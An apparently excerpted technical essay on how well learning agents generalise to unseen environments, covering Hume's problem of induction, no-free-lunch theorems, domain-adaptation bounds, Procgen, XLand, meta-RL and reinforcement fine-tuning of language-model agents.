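A world model can fit everything an agent has seen and still be wrong about what comes next. In 1739 the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past, which is now called the problem of induction. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, explains it with Hume's example of bread. All the bread a person has eaten has nourished her, so she expects the next loaf to nourish her too. This assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic can't prove that assumption, because nature could change tomorrow without contradiction. Experience can't prove it either, because arguing that nature will stay uniform since it has been uniform so far already relies on the assumption. Hume concluded that people form such expectations by habit, not by reasoning, though he thought the habit served them well.

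### No learner is best in every world

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, are mathematical results related to Hume's problem. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a learner that guesses, on each of three mornings, whether its bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. The three bowls can turn out in eight ways. There are 128 possible learners, because a learner has to give one of two answers to each of seven possible records (one before the first bowl, two after one day and four after two days).

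Each of the 128 learners gets all three guesses right in exactly one of the eight histories. It makes one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Across all eight histories, a learner that expects today's bowl to be like yesterday's is therefore right half the time, and so is one that expects the opposite. Guessing by coin flip would do as well. The learners get feedback every day, so the result also applies to an agent that keeps learning after deployment.

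The general theorems cover any method that turns data into predictions, as long as one scores it only on cases it hasn't seen. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies them to cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several methods on held-back data and choosing the one that did best. Over all possible problems, choosing the method that did worst beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it. Yet nobody would choose that way, so everyone must be assuming something about the world that favours cross-validation. Wolpert says no one has managed to state this assumption formally.

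The theorems don't prove that all learners do equally well in the real world, because they average over every possible history as if each were equally likely. Under that assumption, the next bowl has a fifty-fifty chance of being tasty, however many tasty bowls the learner has had. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory* that this makes learning impossible. The real world has stable regularities, such as that unsupported objects fall, so not all histories are equally likely.

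Wolpert uses the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and agrees that his theorems give no reason to believe in it. But he adds that the world's regularity doesn't justify any particular learner, since that learner may handle the world's regularities badly. A learner does well to the extent that its assumptions match the problems it meets. In earlier work, he said that whoever uses a learner must show this match. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that it is Wolpert who must justify the uniform distribution, or indeed any probability distribution over worlds. I think they are right about the claim that all learners are equal, because that claim depends on the distribution.

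A weaker result, which needs no averaging, is that for any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. Every such learner therefore has an inductive bias, something that makes it prefer one explanation of its data over others that fit equally well. Kirk and colleagues expect something similar in reinforcement learning, where a change that improves generalisation in some settings could harm it in others.

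Experience alone is not enough, even in principle, because an agent always needs some assumptions to apply it to a new case. Two agents with identical experience but different assumptions can make opposite predictions about a new case, and their experience so far can't show which is right. More experience will settle that case but leave others open. The useful questions are how specific the assumptions have to be and where they come from.

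### How much a change of setting can cost

Suppose a learner has found a rule that works well in one setting, the source, and now has to use it in another, the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on how badly the rule can do there:

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

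Here $h$ is the rule, and $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ are its error rates in the source and the target.

The middle term measures how much the two settings differ in ways that affect the rules this learner could have chosen. Any two of those rules disagree at some rate in each setting, and half of $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is the largest change in that rate between the two settings for any pair of rules. If the new setting differs only in something that none of the rules use, the term is zero.

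The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of error rates in the two settings that any single rule available to the learner can achieve. It is small if one of those rules works well in both settings.

Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on one group of users' email and then used for a new user. Suppose the filter can use only two rules, and the new user is a journalist who gets many useful emails from strangers. The figures in this example are invented.

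| Rule | Error on the old email | Error on the journalist's email |
|---|---|---|
| Block unknown senders | 2% | 24% |
| Block messages about prizes | 5% | 3% |

Suppose the two rules disagree on 5% of the old email and 25% of the journalist's. Half the divergence is then 20 percentage points. The best single rule for both is to block messages about prizes, and its error rates on the two sets add up to $\lambda$ = 5% + 3% = 8%. The filter has instead learned to block unknown senders, because that worked best on the old email. Its error on the journalist's email can be at most 2% + 20% + 8% = 30%, and is actually 24%. The prize rule would have made fewer errors there, but nothing in the old email showed this.

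A learner can estimate the first two terms before it makes any decisions in the new setting. It measures the source error on its old data. To estimate the divergence, it needs examples from the new setting but not the right answers to them. Roughly, it trains a classifier to tell old examples from new ones, and if the classifier can't, the divergence is small. Estimating from samples adds a term to the limit, but that term shrinks as the samples grow. The learner can't estimate $\lambda$ without right answers from the new setting.

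For the hotel guest whose pipes a plumber has swapped, the shower looks the same as yesterday, so the divergence is zero, and her old rule never failed. Any rule for choosing a direction from how the shower looks is now wrong exactly as often as it used to be right, so $\lambda$ is 100% and the limit guarantees nothing. Hume's problem remains because $\lambda$ is the one term she can't check in advance.

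A few right answers from the new setting help a great deal, and in the guest's case one is enough. Ben-David and colleagues also work out how to weight a small amount of new data against a large amount of old data. The best weighting depends on the divergence between the old and new data and on the amount of each. When they classified the sentiment of texts, an intermediate weighting did better than using only the old data, only the new data, or counting every example equally.

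All of this concerns separate judgements, such as a spam filter's, where a mistake doesn't affect which email arrives next. But when an agent acts, a mistake can put the agent in a situation it has never seen, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

### Training in some of the possible worlds

RL researchers usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of each next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. To study generalisation, researchers use a *contextual* Markov decision process, in which the state has two parts:

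$$s_t = (c, s'_t)$$

The context $c$ stays fixed throughout an episode, while $s'_t$ changes from step to step. For the hotel guest, the context is her hotel's plumbing, and $s'_t$ includes the position of the handle and the temperature of the water. In a medical example from Kirk and colleagues, the context is the patient, who may react to a drug differently from other patients, so treating a new patient means acting in a new context.

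The agent trains in only some of the contexts, $C_{\text{train}}$, but its score is its average return over the whole range:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[R(\pi, c)\right]$$

where $R(\pi, c)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, and $p(c)$ is how likely that context is. In Procgen, a set of video games that generate their own levels, each level is a context. Agents normally train on 200 levels of a game and then take a test on the full range.

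This definition doesn't require the contexts to have anything in common. Kirk and colleagues note that it is easy to invent cases where no amount of training would help with a new context, so researchers need further assumptions. A common one is that the training and test contexts are random draws from the same source. This is true of Procgen by design, but not of a robot that trains in a simulator and then works in a factory.

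### When the best policy in training is a poor one in testing

Even if the contexts come from the same source and the agent can see everything relevant, training can go wrong in a way that has no counterpart in ordinary classification. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map at the entrance. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so reading the map is the best policy there. In a new zoo it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, but training rewarded it for using the map instead.

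Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with a guessing game. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to say which of ten types it is. It loses one point for each wrong guess and guesses again with the same picture, up to 20 times. A deep Q-learning agent trained on 10,000 pictures learned to give one fixed answer to each. On new pictures, it was either right immediately or repeated the same wrong answer until it ran out of guesses. The researchers compared it with a version that guessed at random after a first mistake and another that tried answers in order of likelihood. All three did equally well in training, but both alternatives did better on new pictures.

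Suppose the agent is 60% sure that a picture shows a shirt and 40% sure that it shows a coat, and that these figures are accurate. If it always repeats its first guess, it never succeeds in 40% of cases and loses 20 points in each, for an average loss of 8 points. If it guesses "shirt" first and switches to "coat" when that is wrong, it always succeeds by the second guess and loses 0.4 points on average.

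An agent that can't remember its last guess should choose at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that, without a time limit, it should guess each label with a probability proportional to the square root of how likely that label is. Here that means guessing "shirt" 55% of the time and "coat" 45%, for an average loss of about 1 point. Memory therefore helps a lot, but training must also give the agent a reason to use it. Once the agent knows every training picture, it never makes a mistake in training, so how it would respond to a mistake doesn't affect its reward.

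The agent's training data don't determine how to read every new picture. The label is therefore partly unknown to the agent, even though the picture determines it, just as if part of the picture were covered. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP, after the partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent sees only part of the state. In their version, the hidden part is which environment the agent is in. Each episode takes place in an environment drawn at random from those that fit the agent's training experience, according to how probable each one is. The researchers prove that a policy's expected score in this imaginary problem equals its expected score in the test.

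The best policy for the imaginary problem may not be the best policy in any single environment. Suppose an agent has two buttons. In one possible world the left button earns 1 point and the right one loses 2, and in another the values are swapped. If the worlds are equally likely, an agent without memory loses half a point on average each time it presses either button, so it should press neither, even though that is the wrong choice in both worlds. An agent with memory can press one button, see what happens and press the correct one from then on, as long as it can recover from a wrong first press.

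A policy can also be the best one in nearly every possible world and still be bad on average. If pressing a button earns 1 point in 99% of the worlds that fit the agent's experience and loses 200 in the rest, always pressing it loses about 1 point per turn on average, while deciding by coin flip whether to press it loses about half as much.

Ghosh and colleagues' remedy is to train four policies on different random selections of the training levels, penalise them for disagreeing, and combine them into one that can still choose any action that at least one of them favours. This beat a standard RL method on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. They call this method a crude approximation, since four policies can represent only a little of what the agent doesn't know.

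The result is a problem for agents that practise in a limited set of worlds until nothing in them is uncertain, not for learning from experience in general. The zookeeper could learn to read any map if it trained in enough zoos. If it never saw the same zoo twice, it would sometimes misread a map during training and would learn when to look through the windows instead. The proof also assumes that the agent starts with accurate probabilities for the possible environments, which again raises the question of where good assumptions come from.

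### Where useful assumptions come from

Some assumptions come from an agent's architecture. A convolutional network, the usual kind for processing images, applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, so it tends to treat a ladder on the left like a ladder on the right. Other assumptions come from human text, from which a language model can learn about ladders before it has to climb one. A later section covers how much this helps an agent in unfamiliar environments. Animals get their assumptions partly from evolution, which one can think of as the experience of many earlier animals.

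People bring a great deal of such knowledge to a new task. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much it helps. They built a small browser game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and opens a door. They then made versions with the same layout, goal and shortest route, but with familiar cues removed or changed. They paid 120 people to play each version, and each person played only once. They told the players only which keys to use and to finish as fast as they could.

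| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
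| Plain objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues removed at once | 20 | 40 |

Very general knowledge mattered most. Players managed without knowing what a key looks like, but they struggled when they couldn't tell which things on the screen were objects, or when things that looked alike no longer behaved alike. Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys slowed players down, but they still took only about 3 minutes. In the hardest version they moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. Many others gave up, so the true average time is probably above 20 minutes.

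RL agents of the time couldn't finish this game, so Dubey and colleagues compared people and agents on a smaller one. People needed about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 with unfamiliar graphics. An agent that got extra reward for exploring needed about 4 million actions either way. Removing the cues one at a time made no significant difference to the agent, except that it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked similar. Dubey and colleagues think this is because its convolutional network had a built-in assumption that similar things look similar.

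The experiment is good evidence that people learn new games quickly because they already know a lot. It can't show where that knowledge came from, because the players were adults with years of experience with doors, ladders and probably video games. Prior knowledge also may not explain the whole difference between people and the agent. At the same rate of key presses, 20 minutes is about 60,000 presses, still far fewer than the agent's 4 million, even though the people were playing a harder game. But the players could still use their knowledge of gravity and arrow keys, and RL agents have become more efficient since 2018.

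Knowledge like this can also mislead. In another game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards on the way and scored almost four times as much.

### Built in or learned?

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) argues that machines need something like the "start-up software" of young children. One part is intuitive physics. Dubey and colleagues cite studies in which two-month-old infants already expect an object to move as a connected whole. Another part is intuitive psychology, the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. Lake and colleagues treat both as causal models, which let a child learn faster and predict better. They add that people can build new models quickly partly because they combine known parts in new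 ways and get better at learning itself.

Sutton (2019) takes nearly the opposite view in *The Bitter Lesson*. He writes that researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or other agents, because the world is endlessly complex and any such idea will be too simple. Instead, they should build in only general methods that can discover these things, mainly search and learning.

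Sutton argues from the history of AI. In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes. Each time, he argues, built-in knowledge helped at first but later held progress back, while computation kept getting cheaper and general methods could use more of it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks responded within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He grants that Sutton has many good examples and remarks that Sutton's view fits how many newcomers to AI think.

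The no-free-lunch theorems don't favor either side, because general learning methods have inductive biases too. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, which are assumptions about space. So the two sides disagree about how specific the built-in assumptions should be. Sutton's impressive record of examples is a reason to worry about hand-coding a theory of physics into an agent.

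But Sutton's examples are weaker evidence that an agent's own experience is enough. The 1997 chess program hardly learned, and the speech and vision systems learned from large datasets that people had collected. In these examples general methods beat hand-coded knowledge, but that is compatible with learning mostly from human data. Dubey and colleagues suggest that agents could also acquire the general knowledge themselves, by condensing earlier experience into a form they can reuse. That would give Lake and colleagues much of what they want without breaking Sutton's rule, but the earlier experience would have to be broad enough to include regularities that also hold in the new situation.

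## How do agents trained in simulated worlds do in worlds they have not seen?

Researchers can measure how broad an agent's experience has to be by training it in some simulated worlds and testing it in others, which may have new layouts, goals or rules. Before about 2018, most researchers tested game-playing agents on the same levels used in training, so an agent could get a high score by memorising what to do.

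### More levels matter more than more practice

CoinRun is a video game that OpenAI researchers built to reveal when agents memorise the levels they practise on. A character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end without touching obstacles. The coin is the only reward. A program builds each level from a number called a seed, which determines the level's difficulty, layout and number of obstacles. The same seed always produces the same level, so researchers can choose which levels an agent practises on and keep others for the test.

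Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more agent on a practically endless supply. Each agent practised for 256 million steps, so their experience differed only in how varied it was. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents solved with the better of two network designs.

| Number of training levels | Solved in training (%) | Solved on new levels (%) |
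|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After 100 levels, an agent that was almost perfect on familiar levels failed a third of the new ones. The gap had nearly closed at 4,000 levels. (The score can't show whether an agent wants the coin or merely runs right, since the coin is always at the right end.)

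The number of levels needed also depends on the task. In a maze game where the agent saw only a small patch around itself and had to remember the rest, training on 16,000 mazes still left a gap of 12 points, and it took 64,000 to reduce it to one point.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels and tried several standard ways to prevent memorising, such as covering random patches of the picture with coloured rectangles. All the methods helped, and making the agent act more randomly helped most, perhaps because an agent whose moves sometimes go wrong has to learn to cope with more positions.

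Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to Procgen, whose 16 games include CoinRun. Agents overfitted to small sets of levels in almost every game, and it took up to 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and new ones. In many games, adding levels eventually raised the training scores too. The researchers think the easier levels in a large set teach skills that help with the harder ones.

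In another experiment, agents played each game's levels in a fixed order and started again from the first level after every failure, which is roughly how agents train on Atari games. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. Testing them on levels in a random order showed that they had learned "almost nothing" about the game's levels in general. This is a good reason to be careful with older claims that an agent had mastered a game.

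Agents still do worse in new worlds than in the ones they trained in. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports significant gaps between training and test performance for leading algorithms in all 16 Procgen games under the standard test. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trained 3,000 CoinRun agents on 20 levels each and tested them on 500 new ones, to predict from an agent's network weights how well it will generalise. Such a prediction would be useful because, as CoinRun shows, an agent's training score is a poor guide to its performance on new levels.

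### New levels are the easy case

A new CoinRun level is a new instance of a familiar task. Kirk and colleagues sort 55 research environments by what changes between training and test. The starting situation, such as the layout, changes in 42 of them, the appearance in 29, the reward in 20 and the rules in 19. Only one environment changes the rules alone, and none changes the reward alone. Procgen changes only the starting situation and the appearance. These changes are more common because it is easier to rearrange objects or alter their appearance than to write a simulator with adjustable rules. Most of the evidence on generalisation is therefore about milder kinds of novelty, such as new layouts and appearances.

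How different a new situation is from the old ones also matters. In an example from the survey, an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test at friction 0.7 and gravity 1 is within its experience. A test with both at 0.5 is a new combination of familiar values. A test at friction 0.2 requires extrapolation, and Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard RL to manage it. They think it takes prior knowledge, strong built-in assumptions or some learning in the new situation. They consider an entirely new category, such as an unfamiliar kind of object, harder still.

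Researchers can't separate these cases using games that build levels from seeds. They pick a number and get a level, without knowing whether it requires a new combination or an extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend environments in which a program fills in the details but researchers control the important factors.

### New goals in XLand

XLand, which DeepMind built in 2021, is a simulated 3D world in which both the layout and the goals change. A task combines a landscape, a goal for each player and the behaviour of the other players. Goals are made up of simple relations, such as being near something, being on it, seeing it or holding it. For example, a player might have to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent receives its goal as an input, sees the world through its character's eyes, and earns a point for every step at which the goal is met. Each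 attempt lasts 900 steps, which is two minutes.

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, found that plain reinforcement learning on a fixed mix of tasks failed because most tasks were too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. They added an automatic curriculum, a program that chooses training tasks to suit the agent's current ability. It ran the agent and a policy that acts at random for ten episodes each on every proposed task. It kept the task only if the agent seldom scored high but reliably beat the random policy, and the random policy scored badly.

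The designers also changed the reward in early training. Once an agent reached its goal, it earned its next reward by undoing what it had done, then another by reaching the goal again, and so on. This gave it a reason to keep changing things, which was risky under the normal reward. Without these aids the agents learned nothing useful. That counts against a strong version of the reward-is-enough hypothesis, because the agents needed a good deal of help from the designers beyond the simple reward.

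The final agent, which had trained on about 700,000 different games, earned some reward in 95% of 11,746 test tasks, including every one that people could solve. A single successful step was enough to count. The agent also did well on stricter measures. It scored 112% of a reference score on the median game and 82% at the 10th percentile, where the researchers computed the reference from the best mixture of their trained agents. On 42 human-designed tasks, such as Capture the Flag, which the agent had never played, it met its goal for an average of 585 of the 900 steps.

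This is much broader than anything Procgen can show. But the test goals used the same relations as the training goals, and the objects came in the same three colours and four shapes. The controls and physics also never changed, so the agent was mostly handling new combinations of familiar parts.

### Learning to learn within an episode

An agent can't know a hidden rule in advance, so the best it can do is discover it quickly. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains agents to do this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns through small changes to its network weights, which is far too slow for a task that lasts a minute. In the most common form of meta-RL, the agent plays the same task several times in a row and keeps its memory when the task resets between trials. Rewards in later trials count too, so training across many thousands of tasks favours networks that use the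 early trials to gather information. At test time, researchers freeze the weights, so the agent stores everything it learns about the new task in its memory.

For example, a game might contain three objects. Only one pair combines into something valuable, and trying a wrong pair ends the trial. An agent without memory succeeds in a third of its trials, however many it gets. An agent that remembers the results of earlier trials succeeds a third of the time in the first trial, two thirds in the second and always in the third. Remembering gives no advantage within a single trial, so training has to run over several.

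DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, is the largest test of this idea in a simulated world. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), Bauer, Baumli and colleagues extended XLand with rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come near each other. Each task has its own rules, and some or all of them can be hidden from the agent. There are over 10<sup>40</sup> possible tasks. A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and in training the agent got one to six trials per task.

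AdA's curriculum picks tasks by regret, which is how much worse an agent does than the best possible agent on the same task. If the best possible score is 10 and the agent gets 4, the regret is 6. Regret is zero on tasks the agent has mastered and on impossible tasks, because no agent could do better on them. Tasks with high regret are therefore ones the agent could still learn. Nobody knows the best possible score on a new task, so the program estimates regret from signs such as the agent's prediction errors. It keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimates and replaces them as the agent improves.

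AdA's memory is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer can access individual moments from its past. A recurrent network with only a running memory did not adapt in this world, but it reached most of the transformer's performance when the researchers also gave it access to stored moments.

The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same source as the training tasks. Its score improved with more trials on over 80% of them, and the largest gain came between the first trial and the second. In one task designed by people, it tried different pairs of objects until it found the right pair, then got faster at fetching it. With eight trials, it came close to the score of a version of AdA that had trained on the test tasks. On 30 tasks designed by people, its median score rose about as fast as that of human players, although the players complained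 of lag in the game, which may have held them back.

AdA failed a few tasks that people solved. In one, called Spacer Tool, a player has to use one object to move another, which almost never comes up in XLand. The limits of its training showed in other ways too:

- With up to six trials per task in training, AdA stopped improving after about 13 trials in the test. When the researchers trained it with up to 24 trials and a longer memory, it kept improving for over half an hour.
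- A training pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results on new tasks than a pool of 200 million, especially for the larger network.
- Human demonstrations sometimes helped a great deal, but they couldn't make up for what the training tasks left out.

So AdA learned a way of learning that works for the kind of task it practised on. This is still an advance on CoinRun, since AdA could handle rules it had never seen. But it adapts as fast as a person only after 100 billion steps of training. If a step is one of its observations, that is about 420 years of play, far more than a person could ever have.

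### From the simulator to a robot

No simulator matches reality exactly, and a policy that relies on the simulator's exact friction may fail on a real machine. Domain randomisation trains the agent in many versions of the simulator, which differ in properties such as friction, weight and lighting, in the hope that reality will resemble one of them. In 2019 OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube. The training program adjusted the range of simulated conditions according to the hand's performance, a technique Kirk and colleagues describe as automatic domain randomisation.

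*Space Robotics Bench* (2025) measures how varying the training world affects simulated robots. In a task about collecting rock samples, one agent trained with unchanging rocks and another with rocks that a program kept varying. When they met unfamiliar rocks, the first agent's performance fell by nearly half, while the second agent's stayed high. Varied training gave only a slight advantage in walking over varied ground. The unfamiliar rocks seem to have come from the same kind of generator as the second agent's training rocks, so they were probably within the range it had trained on.

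Domain randomisation can only be relied on within the range of conditions the simulator covers. If the simulator varies friction from 0.5 to 1, a robot gripper is trained to hold on at every value in between. If the real surface is wet and has a friction of 0.2, the gripper needs a firmer grip than training ever rewarded, and what the network does is largely accidental. The simulator also has to vary the right things. Designers who vary friction and weight may forget the delay between a command and the motor's response, and the robot then learns to rely on one exact delay. The method therefore depends on people foreseeing what could be different, which is hard to do for novel situations.

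Agents sometimes do well outside the range of conditions they trained on. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) describes policies that learned to carry things under extreme gravity and did well in simpler versions of the task. Training on a hard case may prepare an agent for easier ones, but this result gives no reason to expect that training on easy cases prepares it for harder ones.

Making the range as wide as possible has drawbacks too. Kirk and colleagues note that heavier randomisation makes training harder and often much less efficient. A gripper that can't measure how slippery an object is must also use the same grip for every object, and this compromise gets worse as the range widens. Memory helps, as it did in AdA, because the gripper can detect the first slip and tighten its hold. Bauer and colleagues describe the training of OpenAI's robot hand as meta-learning for this kind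 of adaptation.

### Do more varied worlds still help?

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that training in more varied worlds still helps agents generalise more widely, but mostly to the kinds of change that the training worlds contain. Much of this work produces that variety automatically. MAESTRO, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), extends the regret-based curriculum by choosing the environment and the opponent together. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates tasks whose aim is to discover new machine-learning algorithms.

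The order of the training worlds matters as well as their number. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), agents trained in only one of the easier environments often earned high rewards there but failed in the hardest one. Agents trained on an automatically generated series of increasingly hard environments solved the hardest one every time, except for one agent whose series contained only the two hardest. However, the series seems to have ended with the test environment itself, so the result is better evidence that gradual steps help an agent learn something difficult than that they prepare it for something unseen.

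Generative models can now produce the training worlds too. *EmbodiedGen V2* (2026) turns a written description into a 3D scene, then repairs and checks the objects so that simulated robots can handle them. *RoboScape-R* (2025) replaces the conventional simulator with a world model that predicts the next image and the reward, and a robot policy practises inside it. It argues that one model trained on many scenes can offer more variety than a simulator built for one type of environment. This is plausible, but an agent that practises in a learned world can also pick up that world's mistakes, as the policy in Kieto's battle game did.

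*SIMA 2* (2025) describes the most direct test so far. DeepMind had an agent built on its Gemini model practise in cities produced by Genie 3, a model that generates worlds an agent can move around in. The tasks mainly involved finding the way to something, such as a lollipop in a candy store. DeepMind then tested the agent in generated natural landscapes, where it hadn't practised. It did better on most of the tasks there than it had before practising in the cities, so some of what it learned in the cities also helped in other kinds of places.

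The paper calls this work preliminary. Going from streets to forests changes the scenery and the layout, but the goal is still to find something, so the test is closer to a new CoinRun level than to AdA's hidden rules. It also doesn't show that experience alone is enough, because Gemini learned from human data before the agent began acting, and the original Genie learned to generate worlds by training on recorded video. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* (2026) still calls general-purpose agents that can act across diverse open worlds "largely unexplored", and attributes this mainly to a lack of large, richly labelled datasets.

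Practice in one kind of world can also make an agent worse in another. *Gym-V* (2026) trained vision agents on one category of tasks at a time and tested them on the others. For tasks with a single answer, training on a broad category raised scores in other categories, while training on a narrow one lowered them. Practice in logic raised scores on cognition tasks by 11 points, while practice in cognition raised logic scores by only about 6. In games with many turns, training on one game usually raised scores on another only slightly, and sometimes lowered them. Agents that had practised FrozenLake, where a player crosses a frozen lake without falling through holes, got worse at the number puzzle 2048. In the worst cases, the agents learned a default strategy that worked in the training tasks and kept using it where it was wrong.

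## Does trial and error help language-model agents in unfamiliar environments?

A language-model agent is trained on text about shops, kitchens and keys before it starts to act. Practice could teach it to apply that knowledge in unfamiliar environments, but could also teach it habits that work only in the environment where it practised, as happened to the vision agents that got worse at 2048 after practising FrozenLake.

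### How reinforcement fine-tuning works

Reinforcement fine-tuning applies reinforcement learning to a language model that has already learned from text. In a widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times and a program scores each attempt, for example with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

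$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes the words and actions of attempt $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so $A_i$ is about 1.7 for each success and −0.6 for each failure. If all eight fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the task. For an agent, an attempt is a whole episode of actions and observations, so a single number computed at the end may apply to all 30 turns of an episode.

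### Large gains at home, small gains elsewhere

Researchers usually test such agents in the environment where they trained. Xi, Guo and colleagues also tested them in others in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026). They trained two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in one text-based environment at a time. In WebShop, the agent looks for a product that fits a customer's request. In SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine, and in TextCraft, it crafts items as in Minecraft. In ALFWorld, it does household chores, and BabyAI is a small grid world. The table shows the 7B agents' scores out of 100, averaged over eight tries at each task.

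| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, practice raised the score in the training environment by about 51 points for the 3B model and 41 for the 7B model. In the other four environments, it added 3.3 and 3.4 points, respectively.

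Even those small averages overstate the typical gain. For the 7B agents, more than 60% of the gain in environments where they hadn't trained came from tests in BabyAI, the only environment that lists the valid actions at every step. Without those tests, the average gain is about 1.7 points. In SearchQA and ALFWorld, agents that had trained elsewhere did no better on average than the untrained model. Xi and colleagues attribute this to strict rules about valid actions and to uninformative feedback. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, which doesn't tell the agent what to change.

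The worst case is the 7B agent trained in BabyAI. Its WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think it had come to depend on BabyAI's list of valid actions and did poorly without one. That is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B agent had the same training and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4.

Transfer worked best between similar environments. Practice in SearchQA raised the 7B agent's WebShop score by more than 18 points. Before training, the agent tended to paste the customer's entire request into the search bar. In SearchQA it learned to search for the key details and pick them out of the results, a skill that both environments reward. An agent trained in ALFWorld hadn't learned this skill, and in one SearchQA example it kept sending nearly the same query and getting the same results until it failed.

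Practice carried over much better to harder tasks in the same environment. Training a 7B agent only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. This fits the pattern in simulated worlds, where agents can handle new instances of a familiar task long before new rules or a new interface.

### Training in several environments

An obvious remedy is to train agents in more environments. Xi and colleagues trained agents on all 20 ordered pairs of five environments and found that they generally learned the second without losing much of their skill in the first. An agent trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than one trained only there, and its WebShop score barely changed. Agents trained in all five environments in sequence forgot some of what they had learned in ALFWorld and SearchQA, but did about as well as agents trained on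 a random mixture of all five.

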